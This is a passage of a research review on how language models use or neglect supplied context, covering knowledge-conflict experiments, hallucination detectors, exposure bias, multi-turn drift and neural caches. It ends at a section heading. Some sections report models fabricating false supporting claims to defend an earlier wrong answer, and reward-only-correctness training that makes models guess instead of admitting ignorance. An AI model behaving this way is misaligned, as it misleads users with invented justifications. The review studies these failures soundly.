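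Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model makes factual errors even before anyone scores its answers. Generating true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, and no pattern lets a model work out a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This assumes the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often its statements are true. A model that answered only a fixed list of questions and otherwise abstained could avoid such errors.

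Their theory is about factual errors, and only part of it applies to faithfulness. The birthday result doesn't apply when the supplied document gives the birthday, because the model can copy it. The theory also assumes the training data contain no errors. If unsupported content counts as an error, XSum breaks that assumption, and the problem is worse than the theory predicts.

The argument about scoring applies better here. If a document lacks the answer, a guess from memory may earn a point but an abstention can't, so the scoring encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about systems that search for information before they answer. When the document contains an answer, the effect depends on the answer key. A key that dates the Moon landing to 1969 rewards a model for ignoring the museum leaflet, while a key based on the leaflet rewards it for using the context. Threshold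 scoring doesn't solve this problem, because a model can be very confident of a fact that its source contradicts.

### Reinforcement learning and the loss of refusals

Kalai and colleagues show which behaviour the scoring favours, but they don't measure how much it changes a model. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested a similar incentive by using reinforcement learning to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 maths problems. Each correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. All the problems had answers, so "I don't know" never earned a reward.

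They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, including maths problems with key information missing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the questions in one set before this training and 8% afterwards. The other models' refusal rates also fell, and after training no model declined more than 16% of the questions in any of the three sets.

One example shows how this becomes a faithfulness problem. In the original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting at 1 on a board and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The erased number can be worked out from this information, but if the starting number isn't given, there are many possible answers. Given the problem without the starting number, a model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37, although nothing in the problem supported that assumption.

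In a second training run, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for declining to answer them. The three larger models then declined 70% to 99% of the unanswerable test questions, while their accuracy on answerable maths problems mostly fell by 5 points or less. The smallest model changed little. The earlier loss of refusals was therefore largely due to what the training rewarded, and wasn't an inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

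Some of the improvement may have come from excessive caution. The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have got a perfect score. The tests with answerable questions covered only maths.

The experiment supports Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that rewards for correct answers contribute to over-answering on PFaithBench. It doesn't show whether reinforcement learning also makes models favour stored knowledge over a context that contradicts it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reviews earlier studies of such conflicts and notes that they hadn't compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Earlier work on training data suggested that rules a model had seen often would be harder to override with new evidence, but in this paper's experiments they were easier to override.

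## What decides when the context contradicts what the model has stored?

A trained model can take an answer from its context or from its parametric knowledge. When the two agree, researchers can't tell from the output which one the model used, so they create contradictions, called knowledge conflicts, and record which answer the model gives.

### Swapping the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) set up the standard experiment in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. One of their questions asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the accompanying passage gives the answer, "Germany". A program replaced "Germany" throughout the passage with "Taiwan", another answer of the same type. A model that relies on the passage should then answer "Taiwan", but theirs still answered "Germany".

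They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. If $p_o$ is the share of altered passages for which it still gives the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share for which it gives the substitute, the memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

For example, a model that gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and another answer 30% has a ratio of 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%.

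They fine-tuned T5, an encoder-decoder model, on the Natural Questions dataset. The model's ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set but 1.5% on new questions whose answers never appeared there, so most of the memorized answers seem to have come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. On the training questions, the ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest version of T5 (60 million parameters) to at least 50% in the largest (11 billion). It was also higher when the passages used in fine-tuning were less relevant to the questions, which fits the idea that a model learns to use its context only if it needs it.

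The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source. One passage was altered to give "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco". The model had correctly answered "the crazy chicken" before the change, but afterwards it answered "the oiled bird". A conflict can therefore disrupt a model's answer without making it repeat a stored one.

Some substitutions are also too strange to be a fair test. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) cites a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving, for which the program chose "Heartbreak Hotel" as the new answer.

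In *Does the Generator Mind its Contexts?*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by replacing all the evidence with different but genuine evidence. They used questions from Debatepedia, a collection of arguments on public issues. One question was whether citizens are good at making policy. During training, one model learned to answer it from passages about how little voters know. In the test, the passages argued that voters look after their own interests, but the model still answered that voters are not informed enough.

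Hu and colleagues counted an answer as a failure if it was more than 1.25 times as similar to the old reference answer as to the new one. Failure rates ranged from 6% to 15% across versions of T5 and a similar model, BART. In the model they studied most closely, the rate rose with the number of passages and with longer training. These rates are rough, because the measure correlated only 0.43 with human judgments. The researchers had also trained the models on the test questions, which makes repetition more likely than in ordinary use.

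### Familiar facts

A model is more likely to keep its stored answer if it has learned the fact well. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the capital of Poland. They also tested other facts, such as which sport an athlete plays and who wrote certain books. Larger models gave the memorized answer more often (a correlation of 0.53 with size), partly because the smaller models had no memorized answer to give. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name any of the books' authors even without a false statement in the prompt, so their answers matching the context is weak evidence that they favor it over memory.

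In 17 of the 31 models, memorized answers were clearly more common for countries whose names occur often in ordinary text. The pattern disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These models may have trained on so much text that they learned even obscure capitals well, or the word counts may poorly reflect their training data.

Researchers can also vary familiarity by date, because a model can't have stored an event that happened after its training data ends. For *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) wrote passages that each state a plausible false answer to a question. The questions cover 1,827 facts from before the models' cutoff dates and 1,802 from after them. A neutral prompt told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed if the two conflicted. A second prompt told them to check whether the passage was trustworthy, but to use it as the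 primary basis for the answer. The table gives the percentage of false answers that each model adopted.

| Model | Before cutoff, neutral prompt | Before cutoff, passage primary | After cutoff, neutral prompt | After cutoff, passage primary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 93.4 | 89.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 88.8 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 94.0 |
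| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 80.5 | 94.2 |

With the neutral prompt, every model adopted more false answers about recent events than about older ones, and the difference was largest for GPT-5.1 and o4-mini. But knowing the fact doesn't fully explain why a model resists a false answer. Without a passage, GPT-4.1 Mini answered 60% of the older questions correctly and o4-mini 62%, yet GPT-4.1 Mini adopted the false answer more than twice as often.

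The instructions also had a large effect. In another test on 902 recent events, Lai and Huang told the models to prefer the passage but didn't ask them to check it, and all five adopted about 97% of the false answers. Adoption therefore rose more because of the instruction to prefer the passage than because of the request to check it. A prompt that gave priority to the model's own knowledge restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had abandoned under the second prompt. Which behaviour is better depends on whether the passage or the stored answer is right.

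Smaller changes in wording can matter just as much. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that came from memory by up to 95 percentage points by rephrasing the question, for instance as a sentence beginning "Of course". A rate measured with a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles conflicts in general.

The effect of tuning varies too. Pandere and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models less willing to accept a bare false sentence. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, memorized answers fell by 13 points on average in the tuned Qwen3 models but rose by 21 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral 3 models.

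### Plausible and prominent evidence

Models follow a false passage less often when its answer is less plausible. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) altered the answers in documents for 1,294 questions by different amounts. One question asked for a drug's maximum daily dose, which was 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document and correctly gave 30 mg with it. When the dose in the document was changed to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg, but when it was changed to 3 mg or 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20 mg. It also accepted Sevastopol as a man's birthplace instead of Simferopol, but rejected "Simpsonsopolis".

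Wu and colleagues also found that a model followed the document less often if it had assigned its own answer a high probability beforehand. The 2024 commercial models they tested differed widely. When the stored answer was correct and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

More supporting detail makes a false claim more influential. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models gave the false answer more often, by a median of 19 points. Other material can reduce that influence. Adding four related documents made GPT-4o and Claude Opus less likely to follow the altered document.

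Extra length has no consistent effect by itself. Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. This raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, but the same text often lowered the share in other model families, by as much as 39 percentage points.

### When errors aren't recalled answers

Stored knowledge can affect how well a model uses a document even when that knowledge doesn't supply the answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles with invented ones. They kept the structure the same so that each question still needed the same reasoning.

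All nine models did worse on the invented documents. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, including 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But when a model got one of these questions wrong, its answer matched the real-world answer only 1% to 3% of the time.

This low rate doesn't show that models rarely recall stored answers in a conflict, because the replacement also changed the names in the questions. A question about the Apollo program became one about a program that doesn't exist, which gave the model few cues to the stored answer. Accuracy was usually lowest when Tighidet and colleagues replaced about half of the names and numbers, which left familiar names attached to false facts. This suggests conflict lowers accuracy beyond the effect of unfamiliarity.

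### How the two sources meet inside a model

Each transformer layer applies attention and then a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two prompts differ only in a passage, only attention can introduce that difference into a later token's vector.

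When a model is about to write the year of the Moon landing, attention therefore has to bring in "1968" from the leaflet. The feed-forward network has no direct access to the leaflet, but when it receives a vector that represents the first Moon landing, it can add information from training that favours "1969".

Attention in each layer consists of several units called heads, some of which specialize in copying. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more probable. If "Sadiq Khan" occurs early in an article, for example, the head helps the model write "Khan" after the next "Sadiq". Retrieval heads find the relevant passage in a long context and copy from it, even when the words before the answer in that passage differ from the words the model has just written.

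Meng and colleagues (2022) traced the recall of facts about a subject to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, which is part of the evidence that feed-forward layers supply stored facts. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the output layer to the vectors after each layer to see which answer those vectors favoured. The stored and contextual answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This shows where the preference becomes visible but not which component caused it.

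### Interventions on heads and pathways

Researchers test what causes a model's answer by changing part of its computation and checking whether the answer changes. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) confirmed earlier findings that strengthening or weakening certain heads changes how often a model answers from stored knowledge rather than from the context. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), the context was an image that contradicted common knowledge. In LLaVA-NeXT, strengthening the heads that favoured stored knowledge and weakening those that favoured the image raised the share of answers based on stored knowledge to 74%.

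These results are difficult to turn into a reliable control. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* found that the heads' effects depended on the subject, especially in larger models. Fouilhé and colleagues describe work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which heads that favoured the context and heads that favoured memory could switch roles when the conflict changed slightly.

Chen and colleagues instead removed all the information that attention heads carried directly from the evidence. They used real hallucinations from RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs with human annotations, and restarted the text just before the false or unsupported fact. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters chose the supported fact about 62% of the time under normal processing, but only 8% to 14% of the time with this information removed. The drop was not just a result of general damage, because in a related test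 on facts that the models had stated correctly, weakening attention to other text left almost all of the facts unchanged.

They also tried the reverse, at points where the models had chosen the wrong token. Adding four times the evidence's normal contribution made the models choose the supported token in 32.5% of cases, compared with 5% for a random change of the same strength. The share of continuations that stated the supported fact rose from 29% to 57.5%. These causal results show that some hallucinations happen because evidence the model has processed affects the choice of token too weakly. In the other cases, even the stronger signal wasn't enough to correct the output.

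Weakening the feed-forward updates, like weakening attention, reduced the models' preference for the supported fact. The effect was clearly smaller than that of weakening attention in only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Feed-forward layers must therefore help process the context as well as supply stored knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show that they supplied the wrong facts.

### A part of the hidden state that carries context

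Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, looked for signs of context use in the model's hidden states. Changing a hidden state in some directions has almost no effect on the output layer's scores. They took the 5% of directions with the least effect, known as the dark space, and shuffled the hidden states' components in those directions among the tokens in four middle-to-late layers. As a control, they shuffled the components in other directions, chosen to cause about the same general damage to the model's predictions.

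They tested the models on altered passages like those Longpre and colleagues devised. Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer 88% of the time normally, 81% after the control and 22% after the dark-space shuffle. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions without a passage barely changed. The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the preference fell from 83% to 65%. Amplifying the dark part made both models follow the passage more often, although in Llama this worked only up to a point.

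Disrupting the dark space raised the probability of the stored answer, but no more than it raised the probability of an unrelated name of a similar kind. Weakening the context therefore doesn't automatically make a model fall back on its memory, and an answer that the context doesn't support doesn't necessarily come from memory.

### Detecting neglect of the context

Several detectors use these internal signals to predict whether an answer is unfaithful. *Lookback Lens*, by Chuang and colleagues (2024), measures how each head divides its attention between the supplied context and the text the model has already written:

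$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{a_{\text{context}}}{a_{\text{context}} + a_{\text{new}}}$$

Here each $a$ is the average attention to a token in that part of the text. A simple classifier learns from labelled examples which heads' ratios are associated with hallucination. This association is a correlation, because the ratio measures where a head attends but not whether the information there affects the next word.

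Sun, Zang and colleagues (2025) combine two scores in their detector ReDeEP. The context score measures how closely each new token matches the parts of the source that copying heads attend to. The stored-knowledge score measures how much each feed-forward network changes the predicted probabilities, which are computed by applying the output layer before and after the network. A token looks suspicious if its stored-knowledge score is high and its context score is low. But a feed-forward network may also change the prediction because it is processing the source, so a high stored-knowledge score doesn't prove that the model is recalling stored knowledge.

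Kuleshova and colleagues' detector, DarkLens, keeps the stored-knowledge score but replaces the context score with the share of the hidden state's length that lies in the dark space:

$$\text{DMR} = \frac{\lVert P_{\text{dark}}\,h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

$P_{\text{dark}}$ keeps only the dark part of the hidden state $h$. A low ratio suggests that the model makes little use of its context. Unlike ReDeEP, DarkLens doesn't need to store the attention weights.

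The table compares the detectors with two simple measures of a model's confidence. The scores are AUROC values, which give the chance that a detector rates a random hallucinated response as more suspicious than a random faithful one. Guessing scores 0.5. Each range covers three models, or six for XSum.

| Method | Long answers (MS MARCO) | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | One-sentence summaries (XSum) |
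|---|---|---|---|
| DarkLens | 0.71–0.77 | 0.58–0.66 | 0.65–0.71 |
| ReDeEP | 0.63–0.72 | 0.57–0.63 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Probability of the response | 0.67–0.75 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Entropy, adjusted for length | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.57–0.69 |

DarkLens had the best range of scores on each task, but none of these methods is reliable enough to decide whether to trust a given answer. On long answers, DarkLens beat the plain probability of the response by only 2 to 5 points, and the dark-space ratio alone did about as well as the full detector, so the stored-knowledge score added little. The shuffling experiments show that the dark space affects context use, but the detector's link with hallucination is only a correlation.

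These detectors need access to a model's internal states, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial models. Kuleshova and colleagues tested models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, and results can vary even between models of similar size, as they did for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The proof that information from a passage must pass through attention applies to larger models of the same design, but researchers have to measure again in each model what particular heads do and how strongly the evidence contributes.

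## Why do models drift further as they write more?

When a model begins a summary, its context contains only text it was given. By the end of a long answer, much of the context is text the model wrote itself, including any mistakes. The model can therefore drift because it relies too little on the original context or too much on its own text.

### How errors build up

Exposure bias arises because a model trained with teacher forcing never has to continue from its own mistakes. In use, the model sooner or later writes a wrong word, which becomes part of the context. The context is now unlike those it saw in training, so another error is more likely. The same mismatch may affect systems that search for documents using text the model has generated.

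Even without this effect, a longer text is more likely to contain an error. If each of 50 sentences has an independent 1% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39%. But in this case the fiftieth sentence is no more likely to be wrong than the first.

Exposure bias implies that errors aren't independent. Suppose the chance is 1% while the text is correct but 20% once it contains a mistake. The chance of an error in the fiftieth sentence is then

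$$0.99^{49} \times 0.01 + (1 - 0.99^{49}) \times 0.20 \approx 0.084$$

That is about eight times the chance for the first sentence, and it keeps rising towards 20%. If each sentence after a mistake had a 10% chance of putting the text back on track, the error rate would instead level off at about 3%. How far a model drifts therefore depends on how strongly a mistake affects later text and how often the model recovers from it.

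### A wrong start in translation

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for this effect in a transformer trained to translate German medical texts into English. They tested it on medical texts and on four unfamiliar kinds of text: law, computing, the Koran and subtitles. German speakers rated the translations, and a translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. Hallucinations made up 1% to 2% of the translations of medical texts and 33% to 35% of the rest. For example, the model translated a line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines."

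To see how a model could go so far wrong, Wang and Sennrich measured the probability it gave to each token of the correct translations and of unrelated medical sentences of the same length. On the unfamiliar texts, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable. "Do not" is a reasonable way to begin the line from the Koran, but once the model had written it, the source did little to prevent it from continuing with a familiar medical warning.

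In one experiment, researchers trained a translation model further using minimum risk training, in which the model writes several complete translations and learns to favour those closest to the human one. This exposes the model to its own text during training. The share of hallucinated translations on unfamiliar texts fell to between 26% and 29%, but the quality of medical translations didn't consistently improve.

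The result supports exposure bias as a partial cause. However, most of the hallucinations remained, and some of the improvement may have occurred because minimum risk training, unlike ordinary training, scores whole sentences. Wang and Sennrich also cite Wu and colleagues (2018), who argued that researchers had overstated the role of error propagation and that linguistic features explain part of the drop in accuracy later in a translation.

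### How much each word draws on the source

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much each prediction depended on the source and how much on the translation so far. Their method, layerwise relevance propagation, takes the score of the model's top token and divides it among the inputs, working backwards one layer at a time and keeping the total constant. At each step $t$, the two shares therefore add up to one:

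$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

In translations from English to French, the source text's share of the influence on each new word fell as the translation grew. This isn't necessarily a fault, because each new word has to agree with more of the translation so far, and the model has fewer decisions left about which part of the source to translate next.

When Voita and colleagues replaced the start of the translation with the start of an unrelated French sentence, even a single unrelated token sharply reduced the source's share at every later position. The source kept a larger share in a model trained with minimum risk training, and in one trained on French prefixes with 10% of their words replaced by random ones, which exposed it to faulty prefixes.

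A finding by Voita and colleagues complicates the usual account of exposure bias. The source had a larger share of the influence on the model's predictions when the prefix was the model's own translation than when it was a human one, even though the model was trained on human translations. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model's translations are simpler and so easier to continue. This means that self-written text isn't harmful in itself, and the danger comes from prefixes that are wrong. Models can recover even from those. Voita and colleagues cite He et al. (2019), who found that a language model could return to reasonable text after researchers distorted the preceding text.

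Because the shares for the source and the prefix always add up to one, the method can't distinguish a model that relies too little on the source from one that relies too much on the prefix. It also measures only influence, so a large share for the source doesn't guarantee a faithful translation.

### Repetition and incoherence

The decoding rule, which determines how each token is chosen, can increase or reduce drift. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several partial texts and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) showed that when decoding maximized probability, models such as GPT-2 often repeated the same phrases endlessly, because each repetition made the next one more probable. In these loops the model relies too heavily on its own text, which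 can happen even when it writes nothing false.

Drawing tokens at random from the full distribution breaks such loops but can make the text incoherent. At any given point, tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary would be out of place, and their small probabilities add up. If their combined probability is 1% at every step, a passage of 200 tokens has only a 13% chance of avoiding them all. One bad token can then take the rest of the text in a new direction.

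Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. In the example "So long and thanks for", "all", "the" and "your" have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33 and 0.15, a total of 0.92. With a threshold of 0.9, the program would draw from these three and never write "that". Unlikelihood and contrastive training are meant to prevent repetition by changing the model rather than the way tokens are drawn.

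Maximizing probability can also increase hallucination in translation. In Wang and Sennrich's experiment, models with ordinary training hallucinated in 27–28% of their translations of unfamiliar texts with greedy decoding, and in 37–39% with a beam of 50 partial translations. A wide beam can keep an unrelated translation despite its improbable opening. Because its later words barely lower its score, that translation can end up with the highest score overall.

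### Defending an early mistake

A model may make a false statement because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because the statement fits what it has already written. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these causes by asking ChatGPT and GPT-4, in a new conversation, about their own false claims.

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first asked whether a number was prime, and the answer was always yes. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The third listed 12 flights and asked whether a series of them connected two cities. The answer was always no in the second and third sets. The two models they tested nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. The researchers argue that a transformer can't solve the harder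 prime and flight problems in the single step it takes to write that first word, so it has to guess.

ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 17%. After giving a wrong answer, the models made up false claims to support it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked separately, it answered that 13 is not a factor. When questioned separately like this, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern snowballing.

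The evidence from prime numbers is weaker because a model that always answered "No" would wrongly deny that the number is prime and then correctly deny each proposed factor. This objection doesn't apply to the other two sets, where the models wrongly answered "Yes" at first and then correctly answered "No" about the details. The flight questions are the most relevant to faithfulness, because the prompt listed every flight. A model that invented a flight to support its answer neglected the original context because it relied on its own text.

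Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the models choose tokens, made little difference. Asking them to think step by step helped much more, eliminating errors about senators and reducing error rates to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time. Modern reasoning models also work through a problem before answering, so they avoid the premature yes or no, but they can still build on a mistake in their working.

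### Instructions spread over a conversation

In a conversation, the model's earlier replies stay in the context while the user adds new information. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models combine the two. They split 600 complete instructions into parts, and a simulated user revealed at most one part per turn.

In one maths problem, Jay wants to make 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that is given the melting rate last may already have answered three hours, and then has to replace that answer.

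Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average across six tasks when they received an instruction in parts over several messages than when they received it complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90% to 64% on maths problems. Scores stayed at 95% of the original level when the parts arrived together in one message, so dividing and rewording the instructions explains little of the loss.

The models could still do the tasks in favourable runs. Laban and colleagues repeated each conversation ten times and compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores. The 90th percentile fell by only 16%, but the gap between them more than doubled, to about 50 points. The gap was still around 30 points when the temperature was set to zero for both the model and the simulated user.

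Laban and colleagues found signs of both kinds of drift. The models neglected the original context by giving too much weight to the first and last turns and losing information from the middle ones. They also relied too much on their own text, answering too early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and building on those answers in later turns.

In a test of one remedy, the user repeated every part of the instruction in a single message after the last turn. GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59% to 77%, but it scored 91% when it received the same parts without the conversation. The remaining gap can't be due to missing information, so it helps show how much harm the earlier conversation does. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss to a mismatch between what users mean and what models understand,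 and report that correcting it greatly reduces the loss. That mismatch may explain why models answer too early, but it doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o did worse even after the user had restated everything.

The loss doesn't seem to grow much with the number of turns. Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight parts and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became much less reliable with just two parts, and further splitting made no major difference. This looks more like an early loss that levels off than errors that keep multiplying, although the test covered only short conversations and two older models.

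### Removing the model's own replies

Repeating the instructions did not show whether GPT-4o did worse because of what its earlier replies said or because they made the context longer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took finished conversations of the kind Laban and colleagues designed, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

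Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100 across 2,973 conversations. In a smaller set, replacing the replies with a single "Acknowledged" raised scores by 6.9 points, and repeating the word to match each reply's original length raised them by 6.8. Shortening the context added only 0.1 points, so the content of the replies must have lowered the scores.

This is direct evidence that models can rely too much on their own text, but the average effect is small. Removing earlier replies also removes any useful work they contain. The user's messages stayed the same, so some may have referred to removed replies.

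Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with the complete instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements had no effect, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved the result. Some of those improvements may be luck, since there were about six attempts per conversation and a model's output can vary even at zero temperature. If an unchanged rerun had a 10% chance of doing better, six attempts would produce at least one improvement 47% of the time.

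### False citations in later turns

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures hallucination in three-turn conversations. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model reads each answer and writes a natural follow-up question. Outside programming, the models must cite a source for every factual claim, and an automatic judge searches for the source and checks whether it exists and supports the claim. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions, and counts whole responses instead of claims. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated claims or responses for two models from late 2025.

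| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

The questions are deliberately hard, so these rates don't describe everyday use. Most of the remaining errors with web search involved real sources that didn't support the claim. On research questions, 7% of the claims by Opus 4.5 with web search had a faulty reference, but 29.5% weren't supported by the source they cited. Temperature again mattered little; raising it from 0 to 1 changed the average for Opus 4.5 without search from 60.0% to 59.6%.

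Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated the highest share, 34 of 166. This repetition shows that some errors persist, but unlike Li and colleagues, Fan and colleagues didn't remove the earlier answers to see whether the later ones improved.

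The follow-up questions could also explain the rise in hallucination over three turns. In programming, hallucination fell instead, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the questions becoming narrower, for example from building a program to fixing one function. Narrower questions could have the opposite effect in law or medicine, where they may concern obscure details that a model is more likely to invent. The rise is therefore consistent with both harder questions and too much reliance on earlier answers.

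## Does a memory of the recent text make output more coherent and faithful?

One remedy for a model that makes too little use of its context is to let it copy from the context directly. A local cache does this by storing the hidden states and tokens of the current text. When the model's hidden state resembles an earlier one, the cache raises the probability of the token that followed the earlier state. Caches and similar copying methods have made short stories from small models more coherent and some summaries more faithful. The gains in faithfulness were modest, though, and all came from models that are now old.

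### The neural cache

A word that has occurred once in a text is likely to occur again. For example, "tiger" makes up 2.8% of the words in Wikipedia's article on tigers but only 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole, as Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016) point out in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*. By 1990, speech recognition researchers were using caches that made every recent word more probable.

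The neural cache of Grave and colleagues is more selective, because it also considers the situation in which a word occurred. It stores each hidden state $h_i$ together with the token $x_i$ that came next. To predict the token at step $t$, it compares the current hidden state with all the stored ones:

$$P_{\text{cache}}(w \mid c_t) \propto \sum_{i<t,\; x_i = w} \exp(\theta\, h_t^\top h_i)$$

The sum covers every earlier place where $w$ came next, and $\theta$ sets how much the similarity of the hidden states matters. If $\theta$ is zero, the cache only counts recent occurrences, as the older caches did. Suppose a text says that a jester debated whether to bow to the woman or the king, and then continues "decided to bow to the". The hidden state should now resemble the one before "woman", which also followed "bow to the", so the cache should favour "woman".

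One way to combine the cache with the output layer is to take a weighted average of their probabilities. Another is to add up their exponentiated scores before converting them into probabilities:

$$P(w \mid c_t) \propto \exp(h_t^\top e_w) + \sum_{i<t,\; x_i = w} \exp(\theta\, h_t^\top h_i + \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the weight of the cache. The two versions performed about equally well.

Under the second formula, a cache could help with the jester's problem, in which the output layer can't make "king" and "woman" probable without doing the same for "queen" and "man". Suppose the output layer gives all four words an exponentiated score of 1, so each has a probability of 1/4 if we ignore other words. If the cache contains only "king" and "woman" and adds 9 to each of their scores, the total becomes 22. "King" and "woman" then each have a probability of 10/22, or 45%, while "queen" and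 "man" each have 1/22, or 5%.

Grave and colleagues added the cache to recurrent networks that were already trained. On the Wikipedia collection WikiText-2, a cache of 100 words lowered perplexity from 99.3 to 81.6, and one of 2,000 words lowered it to 68.9. When the network was trained on about 50 times as much text, the larger cache lowered perplexity by 16% instead of 30%.

Another of their tests, LAMBADA, shows that copying can also do harm. In this test, the model predicts the last word of a passage from a novel. In the main set, more than 83% of the passages contain that word earlier in the text, and the cache lowered perplexity from 4,088 to 138. In a control set, only 14% do, and the cache raised perplexity from 94 to 129. The cache had the same weight at every step, so it encouraged copying even when there was nothing useful to copy.

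Pointer networks learn which earlier tokens to copy, and many versions also learn when to copy. They use attention to assign each earlier position a probability that its token comes next. In the pointer sentinel design, the network can also attend to a dummy position, whose share of the probability goes to the ordinary output layer. On WikiText-2, this design reached a perplexity of 80.8, about the same as a neural cache of equal size, but the cache is easier to enlarge because it needs no training.

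### Training with the cache

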